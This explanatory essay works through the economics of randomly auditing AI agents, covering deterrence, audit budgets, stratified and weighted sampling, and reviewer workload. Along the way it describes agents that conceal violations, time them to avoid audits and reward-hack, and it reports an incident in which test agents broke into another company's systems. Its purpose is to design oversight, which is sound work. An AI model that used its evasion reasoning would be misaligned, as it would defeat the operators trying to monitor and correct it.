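Under a fixed audit rule, the chance of detection and the size of the loss matter only through their product. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that can either earn a credential honestly, at a cost of 0.6, or fake a report about its assets. Faking costs 0.2 plus the chance of an audit times a penalty of 2. When the chance of an audit is 5%, faking costs 0.3 in total, so the agent fakes. When it is 40%, faking costs 1.0, so the agent earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%.

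In a repeated contest, the penalty can be the loss of future benefits. Suppose a catch ends the relationship, and let *F* be what the evader expects from all later rounds. An audit rule with coverage *c* and hit rate *h* deters a violation with gain *g* if

$$c\,h\ \ge\ \frac{g}{F}.$$

Suppose an evader earns 1 per round by taking part and could gain an extra 5 from a violation, and audits have a hit rate of 60%. If 1,000 rounds remain after this one, the future is worth at least 1,000, so a *ch* of 0.5% is enough, which means auditing about one episode in 120. If only 100 rounds remain and the evader expects to comply in all of them, the future is worth 100, and the operator has to audit one episode in 12. In the last round the future is worth nothing, so the threat of ending the relationship has no effect.

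An evader that plans to violate later loses more if it is caught early, because it also forfeits the gains from those later violations. It therefore complies for longer than the simple calculation implies. Working backwards from the last round gives the exact point at which it stops complying.

| Coverage | Rounds at the end in which the evader violates | Average number of violations that go undetected |
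|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 138 |
| 10% | 29 | 13 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.6 |

An operator could therefore audit lightly for most of a long deployment and much more heavily near its end. Keeping the end date uncertain would also help. If every round had a 1% chance of being the last, the future would always be worth 99, and coverage of about 8.4% would deter violations in every round.

A long future does not deter every violation. If a single violation were worth 5,000 to the evader and the future only 1,000, the threat of losing that future would not deter it, even if the monitor caught every violation. The threat also works only if the evader cares about later episodes, because a model with no stake in what happens after the current task loses nothing when the operator withdraws it.

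The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, helps explain how an operator might keep its promises without a formal commitment. If the players are patient and the game has no known end, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each side does better than it could guarantee on its own. Each side keeps to the arrangement because breaking it would lead to worse outcomes later.

Suppose the operator loses 50 from each undetected violation in the one-round game above. At the equilibrium, it then loses an average of 1 per episode, 0.1 from audits and 0.9 from undetected violations. Now suppose the evader complies as long as the operator keeps auditing, but returns to the one-round equilibrium after any lapse. Skipping the audits saves the operator 0.1 once but adds 0.9 to its loss in every later episode, so the operator does better to keep auditing whenever the chance of another episode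 is above 10%.

But the theorem doesn't predict that the players will reach this outcome, because constant low-level violation can also be an equilibrium of the same repeated game. The argument also requires the evader to notice when audits stop, which is difficult if the operator keeps them secret. And if both players know when the game ends, the arrangement fails in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. Von Stengel proved that every equilibrium of the inspection game with a fixed number of periods gives the same payoffs, so patience can't produce a better one.

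### Agents that can hide the evidence

The hit rate is fixed in these games, but an agent that expects an audit may work to conceal its violations. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study an agent that chooses whether to break the rules and how much to conceal. They find that more auditing deters some agents but leads those that still break the rules to conceal more, so the chance of catching them can fall.

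For example, suppose an agent gains 2 points from a violation and loses 10 if caught, and an audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. The agent can give up 1 point to conceal the violation, which cuts the detection rate to 20%. At 15% coverage, the agent does better by violating openly, and the operator catches it 12% of the time. At 30% coverage, it does better by concealing the violation, and the catch rate drops to 6%. An operator who saw only the catches might conclude that violations had halved. Coverage has to reach 50% before this agent complies.

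The operator can reach the same result with far fewer audits by raising the penalty. If the agent lost 100 each time it was caught, an audit rate of 5% would be enough. With people, limited wealth usually caps the penalty. The developer of an AI agent writes its training objective, so the developer can in principle set a penalty of any size.

According to Gans and Holden, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment, penalties can exceed the reward for the task, and the agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit is coming. If the agent in the example could erase all the evidence by giving up 1 unit of payoff, it would still come out 1 unit ahead, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. The operator would then have to improve the records, increase the payoff lost to concealment, or reduce the gain from breaking the rules.

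The timing of the draw matters because an agent that knows about an audit in advance can comply in that episode and violate in the others. If finding out lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, it still comes out ahead when coverage is below 75%, because its gain from violating in the remaining episodes is 2(1 − *c*). The penalty doesn't affect this calculation because the agent never risks one. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to advance knowledge. The simplest remedy is to make the draw after the episode ends, as in Agarwal and colleagues' proposal for random review.

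*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies an AI that can't tell whether a task is real or a test. If the AI is misaligned, this uncertainty may lead it to reveal itself in a test, or to behave well in real work in case that work is a test. Standard tests may neither expose nor deter a misaligned AI that recognises them.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The test gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. An agent caught cheating would therefore earn nothing, the same as one that stopped. Even with a 95% chance of detection, cheating on a task worth 1 would earn 0.05 on average, so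 stopping would have been the better choice if it had earned any more than that.

The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden conclude that the failures lay in the size of the penalty and in a grader fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn how it worked. Some agents also believed they had already lost their credit, so the threat of disqualification no longer gave them a reason to stop.

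### Models that do not weigh penalties

A trained model may not compare gains and penalties as Becker's offender does. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options. They also point out that an agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the developer's resources. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that the operator knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its abilities. They base their incentives on the fact that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks.

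Agarwal and colleagues reply that their model does not require an AI to calculate consciously. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. An AI that receives less reward for violations during training should commit fewer of them, whether or not it reasons about being caught. This answers the objection for training, but a deployed AI's weights usually stay fixed, so if the operator raises the audit rate after training, the AI can respond only if it learns of the change and takes it into account.

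Training can also select for concealment without any deliberate plan. In Hochberg (2026), *Fixed or just hidden?*, a penalty removes the reward for any cheating that a monitor detects, and training then favours whichever behaviour earns the most. Suppose success earns 1, cheating subtracts 0.05 and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. If the monitor detects 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, open cheating earns 0.15 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.70. On an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, training will favour concealment. As concealment spreads, the share of cheating that the monitor flags falls from 80% to 20%, so the penalty may seem to have worked.

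A fine on top of the lost reward can stop this only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than innocent work. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the fine in this example would have to be more than 4.7 times the reward. If the monitor flagged only 5% of concealed cheating, no fine would be large enough. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because changing them could teach models to conceal.

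Two other changes avoid the problem in Hochberg's model. Developers can remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for example by repairing the fault that makes cheating possible. They can also reward the AI model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, a model that recognises an impossible task would need a reward of more than 0.70 for reporting it. Developers would have to check some of these reports, because a model that could get almost full reward by calling a task impossible might give up on tasks it could solve.

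## Setting audit budgets and choosing what to check

An operator who commits to random audits must also decide how many to run and which episodes to audit. The number depends mostly on how many violations it takes for an evader to do serious harm. The choice of episodes depends on what the evader stands to gain, how well the monitor ranks episodes by suspicion, and how many flagged episodes people have time to read.

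### Coverage for a given harm

Suppose the harm takes *k* violations and the operator wants a chance *T* of catching at least one of them. Each violation has a chance *ch* of detection, where *c* is the coverage and *h* the hit rate. Setting the chance of missing all *k* equal to 1 − *T* and solving for coverage gives

$$c=\frac{1-(1-T)^{1/k}}{h}.$$

With a target of 95%, the formula gives the following coverage.

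| Violations the harm takes | 60% hit rate | 90% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 3 | Out of reach | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 59% |
| 10 | 43% | 29% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.7% |

When *k* is large, the required coverage is close to 3/(*hk*), so a harm that takes ten times as many violations needs about a tenth as much.

The formula counts a catch on the last violation as a success. If audits happen after an episode ends, that catch comes too late to prevent the harm, so a harm that takes ten violations requires 47% coverage instead of 43%. If results take so long that only catches on the first five violations can still prevent the harm, the operator needs 75% coverage.

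The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sizes its nuclear inspections in the same way. It sets a target chance of finding at least one tampered item if a country has tampered with enough items to collect a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. If that takes ten items out of 1,000, and measurements are reliable, the IAEA's approximate formula gives a sample of 259 for a 95% chance. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact answer is at most three items smaller in any case that matters for inspections.

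According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the quantity of material, the time to detection, the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm. An operator who sets a goal only for the chance of detection leaves the other three undefined.

If one violation is enough to do the harm, audits with a 60% hit rate can stop at most 60% of attempts. The operator then has to rely mainly on prevention, such as blocking dangerous actions before the agent executes them or never giving it the password. To let no more than 5% of attempts succeed, prevention would have to stop 94.7% of them if the operator audited a tenth of episodes, and 87.5% if the operator audited every episode. Auditing ten times as many episodes would make fairly little difference, so the money is probably better spent on prevention.

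An audit budget can also be spent on thorough audits of a few episodes or lighter audits of many. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) compared the two approaches on 149 recorded runs of workplace agents, 81 of them harmful. A language model audited every action in one version, and only those that simple rules flagged as suspicious in the other.

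| What the model audited | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |
| Actions chosen by untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |

An operator with the budget to audit selected actions in every run could instead audit every action in about 31% of runs. If those runs were chosen at random, the full audits would catch 25% of harmful runs, while the selective audits catch 73%. This advantage depends on good rules for choosing which actions to audit. The untuned rules sent nearly three times as many actions to the auditor as the tuned rules and caught half as many harmful runs.

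### Dividing audits by stakes

Auditing all tasks at the same rate is wasteful if some offer an evader much more than others. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of task, in which a successful violation is worth 10, 5 and 1 to the evader. Audits are perfect, a caught violation earns nothing, and the operator can audit 30% of episodes on average. If the operator audits each kind at 30%, the evader does best by targeting the first kind, where its expected gain is 10 × 0.7 = 7.

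To reduce that, the operator moves audits to the most tempting kind. Coverage of 50% there lowers the expected gain to 5, the same as an unaudited violation of the second kind. From then on, the operator has to raise coverage of both kinds together, keeping their expected gains equal, until the budget runs out. If *u* is the final gain, then

$$10(1-c_1)=5(1-c_2)=u,\qquad c_1+c_2=0.9,$$

which gives *u* = 3.7.

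| Value of a violation | Uniform coverage | Expected gain | Coverage by stakes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 7.0 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 0% | 1.0 |

Das and colleagues point out that this procedure, known as water-filling, minimises the largest gain from cheating under a fixed budget. If every kind of task offers the same gain, the procedure produces uniform coverage.

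Allocating audits by stakes helps even more when the tempting tasks are rare, because covering them thoroughly takes little of the budget. If the three kinds make up 5%, 25% and 70% of episodes, the same budget covers 91%, 81% and 7% of them, respectively. The evader's best expected gain is then 0.9, compared with 7.0 under uniform coverage.

A penalty can turn an evader's reduced gain into a loss. If a caught evader also loses 20, a violation worth *v* has no expected gain once coverage reaches *v*/(*v* + 20). That threshold is 33%, 20% and 5% for the three equally common kinds, an average of 19%, which is well within the budget. Uniform coverage of 30% would use about 50% more audits and still fail to deter violations of the first kind.

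The operator doesn't need many categories. In simulations by Das and colleagues, results improved quickly as the number of categories rose from two, then levelled off at a moderate number.

Leaving any kind of task unchecked is risky because the operator has to guess the stakes. An operator usually has a better idea of the harm a violation would do than of its value to the evader, and the two can differ. If the kind of task that seemed to be worth 1 is really worth 8, the evader can gain 8 there with no risk, which is worse for the operator than uniform coverage.

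A random floor, or minimum coverage for every kind, protects against this. A 10% floor for the third kind raises the best expected gain from the other two only from 3.7 to 4.0. The floor wouldn't deter much by itself, since a violation really worth 8 would still bring an expected 7.2, but its main use is to reveal the mistake. If 2% of that kind's episodes contain violations, an operator who audits 1,000 out of 10,000 will find about 20. With no audits, the operator would find none and might take that as a sign of good behaviour.

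### Four ways to draw a sample

Within each kind of task, the operator can also use the monitor's suspicion scores to choose what to audit. Suppose the monitor scores 10,000 episodes, of which 190 contain violations. The 1,000 episodes with the highest scores include 100 of these, and the other 9,000 include 90. The operator can run 1,000 audits, which are again always accurate.

| How the operator draws 1,000 audits | Violations found | Estimate of the base rate | Chance of catching ten low-scoring violations |
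|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every episode is equally likely | 19 | 1.9%, within about 0.8 points | 65% |
| Stratified: a tenth of each kind of task | 19 | At least as precise | 65% |
| Ranked: the 1,000 highest scores | 100 | No information on 9,000 episodes | 0% |
| Mixed: 500 from the top 1,000 and 500 from the rest | 55 | 1.9%, within about 0.8 points | 44% |

Stratified sampling finds no more violations than uniform sampling here, but it guarantees that every kind of task gets its share of audits. Under uniform sampling, a kind of task with only 100 episodes gets ten audits on average and could easily get six or fourteen.

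Ranked sampling finds the most violations and is also the easiest to predict. An evader whose violations get low scores is never audited, however many it commits. Under the mixed rule, every episode has some chance of an audit, so the operator can announce the rule without making any episode safe for a violation, as long as the draw stays secret until the episode ends.

Tax authorities face the same choice. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested selection rules on records from random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For each year from 2006 to 2014, each rule chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000. The paper compared how much money each rule recovered and how accurately it estimated the average underpayment. Every rule chose returns at random for the first two years, to give the models training data.

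| Selection rule | Money recovered | Audits that found under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, weighted by predicted underpayment | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

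Auditing the taxpayers with the highest predictions recovered over three times as much money as random selection, but it gave biased estimates for taxpayers in general. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias by more than half and lost little or no money, since the differences in money recovered among the last three rules were within the margin of error. The weighted draw almost removed the bias, but its estimates varied much more from one trial to the next, so it may not suit an operator who wants to know whether violations rose last month.

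Suspicion can come from sources other than a monitor's score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading transcripts that barely passed or barely failed a test, and successful runs that took surprisingly few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. An operator could put these in the high-suspicion group.

### Recovering the base rate

The mixed sample in the example contains 55 violations in 1,000 audits, a rate of 5.5%, nearly three times the true base rate. The operator can correct this by weighting each violation by one divided by its episode's chance of selection. If πᵢ is that chance, *N* is the total number of episodes, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

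$$\hat b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This is unbiased because an episode with a 5% chance of selection enters the sample one time in 20 and counts as 20 when it does, so it counts as one on average. In the example, the 50 violations from the high-scoring group each had a 50% chance of selection, so each counts as two. The five from the other group each had a one in 18 chance, so each counts as 18. The estimated total is 50 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 190, which is the true number. The estimate is about as precise as one from a uniform sample, and the operator has found nearly three times as many violations.

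The method fails if some episodes had no chance of selection, and it works badly if their chance was tiny. Suppose the operator audits 991 of the high-scoring episodes and only nine of the rest. About 91% of the time, those nine contain no violations and the estimate is near 1%. Otherwise it is 11% or more, because each violation from that group counts as 1,000 violations. Any one estimate is therefore useless, even though the average over many samples is still correct.

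Pinterest uses weighted samples every day to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an item's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item eligible. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

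They also simulated stronger weighting by raising the risk score to a higher power. Using the plain score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring it, and squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. A poor risk score therefore wastes audits but doesn't bias the estimated base rate, provided the operator uses the weights.

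An operator can also have the monitor read every episode and use audits only to measure its mistakes. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies this method to official documents and gets unbiased totals however biased the machine readings are. The operator would take the share of episodes that the monitor flags, then subtract the average difference between its verdicts and the auditors' in a random sample.

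Adding a monitor to random audits can make the estimate more or less precise, depending on the monitor. With 1,000 random audits out of 10,000 episodes, the audits alone give a standard error of 0.41 percentage points. Adding a monitor with an 83% hit rate and 0.4% false alarms reduces the error to about 0.25 points. Adding one with a 98% hit rate and 5% false alarms raises it to 0.65 points, because its many false alarms add more noise than its catches remove.

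Audits are sometimes wrong, and false alarms distort the estimate most when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their reviewing model mainly to avoid false alarms, and measure its error rates on a random part of the same sample.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

False alarms also use up reviewers' time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct by a firm. After a sanction, the firm can pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. There are three possible outcomes: the firm complies, it does harm until the regulator recognises the conduct, or it keeps redesigning. Investing more in monitoring can end the redesigning only if the investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing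 the total harm.

Suppose a violation earns an evader 1 a week until somebody catches it, and starting again costs 5, including any penalty. If the weekly chance of being caught is 10%, each violation lasts ten weeks on average and earns 10, so the evader starts again every time. Raising the chance to 15% lowers average earnings to 6.7, which still covers the cost of starting again. The operator handles about eight cases a year instead of five, but a violation is still in progress every week. The evader gives up after the first catch only when the chance passes 20%. If AI halved the cost of starting again, that threshold would double to 40%.

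*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* similarly distinguishes detecting a violation from recognising a new pattern of conduct. This suggests that an operator may gain more by learning quickly from each confirmed catch than by collecting more flags.

Jin and colleagues also find that when people with limited time review AI flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Once the reviewers are fully occupied, the number of violations they confirm is the number of flags they can read multiplied by the share of flags that are true. That share doesn't depend on coverage, so extra coverage doesn't increase the number of confirmed violations.

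Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes a day, 1.9% of which contain violations, and its reviewers can read 700 flags a day. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for audits of every action, auditing all the episodes would produce about 1,310 flags, of which 155 are true. If the reviewers read 700 of these at random, they would confirm 83 violations. They would confirm the same number if the company audited only a random 53% of episodes, because that would produce 700 flags. Halving the false-alarm rate while auditing every episode would raise the number to 148.

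The selective audits would give the reviewers 717 flags, and reading 700 of them would confirm 135 violations. These cheaper audits therefore confirm over 60% more violations than auditing every action, although they detect fewer. Auditing every action is better only when the reviewers can read more than about 1,170 flags a day. If they can read every flag, reducing false alarms saves time but confirms no more violations, so the operator should spend any extra money on coverage or a higher hit rate.

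Those false-alarm rates are rough because they come from 68 harmless runs, of which the full audit flagged eight and the selective audit flagged four. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, the tuned selective audit flagged 24%. An operator should measure false alarms on the company's own work before choosing between audits.

Letting unread flags queue makes the problem worse. If 1,310 flags arrive each day and reviewers read 700 in order of arrival, a flag that arrives at the end of the tenth day will wait nearly nine days. An evader could commit many more violations in that time, so stopping a slowly accumulating harm requires higher coverage. Dropping a random share of flags would at least let reviewers read the rest promptly.

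Reviewers may also do worse when most flags are false. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report that data labellers miss target cases more often when those cases are rare. In their experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, a fifth of the unlabelled images showed the cells of interest, and labellers missed fewer of them when they got feedback on a more balanced set of practice images. An operator could mix known violations into reviewers' practice cases to keep them used to seeing real ones.

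### Changing coverage after results

Das and colleagues compare fixed audit rules with rules that adjust to the mix of claims agents make, such as how many applicants for a benefit say they qualify for the highest payment. When each audit costs money but the number of audits is unlimited, the adjusting rules do no better than the best fixed rule. The proof requires that when a payment is larger by some percentage, the penalty is larger by at most that percentage. A penalty equal to the amount wrongly claimed plus a flat fee would satisfy this.

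The fixed-budget analysis covers only audit rules that adjust to the claims made, because a fixed rule could assign more audits to a category than it has claims. The size of the budget matters most in this case. Suppose claims in three categories pay 1, 2 and 3, and an agent caught making a false claim loses the payment plus another 1.5. If everyone claims the top payment and the budget covers 15% of claims, a false claim is worth 3 − 0.15 × 4.5, or about 2.3 on average. An honest claim in the middle category pays only 2, so everyone keeps cheating. If only a few agents made the top claim, the same budget could cover all of them, and a cheater would lose 1.5. Cheating by everyone remains a possible equilibrium under any rule until the budget covers 22% of agents.

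If an operator aims a fixed number of audits at one suspicious kind of episode, those audits also cover a smaller share of such episodes as they become more common. Copies of one model may all change their behaviour at once, so the budget should be large enough to handle many of them breaking the rules together.

The obvious way to respond to earlier audit results can be worthless. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study a risk that comes and goes, which the inspector can learn about only by checking. A catch proves that the risk is present, and a clean check makes its presence less likely.

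Suppose a risk has a 1% chance of appearing on any day when it is absent and a 4% chance of disappearing on any day when it is present, so it is present a fifth of the time. Each day it is present, there is a 10% chance of a violation, which does 100 units of harm unless somebody is checking. A day of checking uses resources equivalent to 1 unit of harm. Checking is therefore worthwhile on a given day only if the chance that the risk is present is above 10%.

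A short-sighted operator checks every day until clean results lower the estimated chance to 10%, then checks on about 56% of days, just enough to keep the estimate there. At 10%, a day of checks costs exactly as much as it saves on average, so skipping the other 44% of days gains nothing. The operator does no better than one who ignores the results and checks every day. Che and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the inspector considers only immediate costs and benefits.

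The operator can fix this by checking for longer. If the operator waits until the estimate falls to 8% and then checks on about 82% of days, each skipped day saves 1 and risks only 0.8 in expected harm. The best policy in the model has this form, and under it the operator never stops checking completely. This policy also deters violations, because the inspector's need for information makes continued checks believable. The extra deterrence disappears if the agents can see the audit results, which is a reason to keep the results private.

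A failed audit, by contrast, is a reason to look harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a rule for AI companies whose models now write most of their code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. These audits test human understanding instead of looking for violations, but the same arithmetic applies. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure.

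| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The auditors would choose some work by random or stratified sampling and some because of warning signs, such as a lack of human review. They could drop a planned audit that looked unnecessary, but not one from the random or stratified sample. They would also report the two groups separately, since the failure rate among suspicious cases can rise just because auditors have become better at choosing them.

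After a failure, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until its staff could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Failures across the whole organisation would lead to changes in the company's safety framework.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter, which gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail. They would treat one failure as a reason for closer scrutiny, but one failure is weak evidence of a serious problem. The chances of reaching different triggers in 17 independent audits are as follows.

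| Failures that trigger more scrutiny | If 5% of work would fail | If 25% of work would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 58% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 21% | 95% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 84% |

Operators might sensibly run a few extra audits after one failure and save resource-intensive responses for the second or third. An operator who wants to check the results after every audit can use a sequential test to set how many failures trigger each response.

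More audits also take more time. For a first trial, Bodkin and colleagues propose 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time auditors. They estimate about 1,000 hours for the auditors (around 45 per audit) and 150 for the company's staff, not counting the time to set up access. They acknowledge that a trial with no failures couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Even if the audits worked perfectly, 22 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%.

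When violations appear to rise, the operator should check the monitor before increasing coverage. When Pinterest's figures jump, Dobi and colleagues have the model relabel the same items, and they send the most influential ones to experts. If the rise is real and the operator increases coverage, the operator must calculate each episode's weight from the coverage on the day it was drawn. Otherwise the base rate will seem to rise with the number of audits.

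An improvement in how well audits detect violations is a better reason to cut coverage than a run of audits that find none. If the hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, the coverage needed for a harm that takes 50 violations falls from 9.7% to 7.3%, so the operator can run a quarter fewer audits without lowering the chance of a catch.
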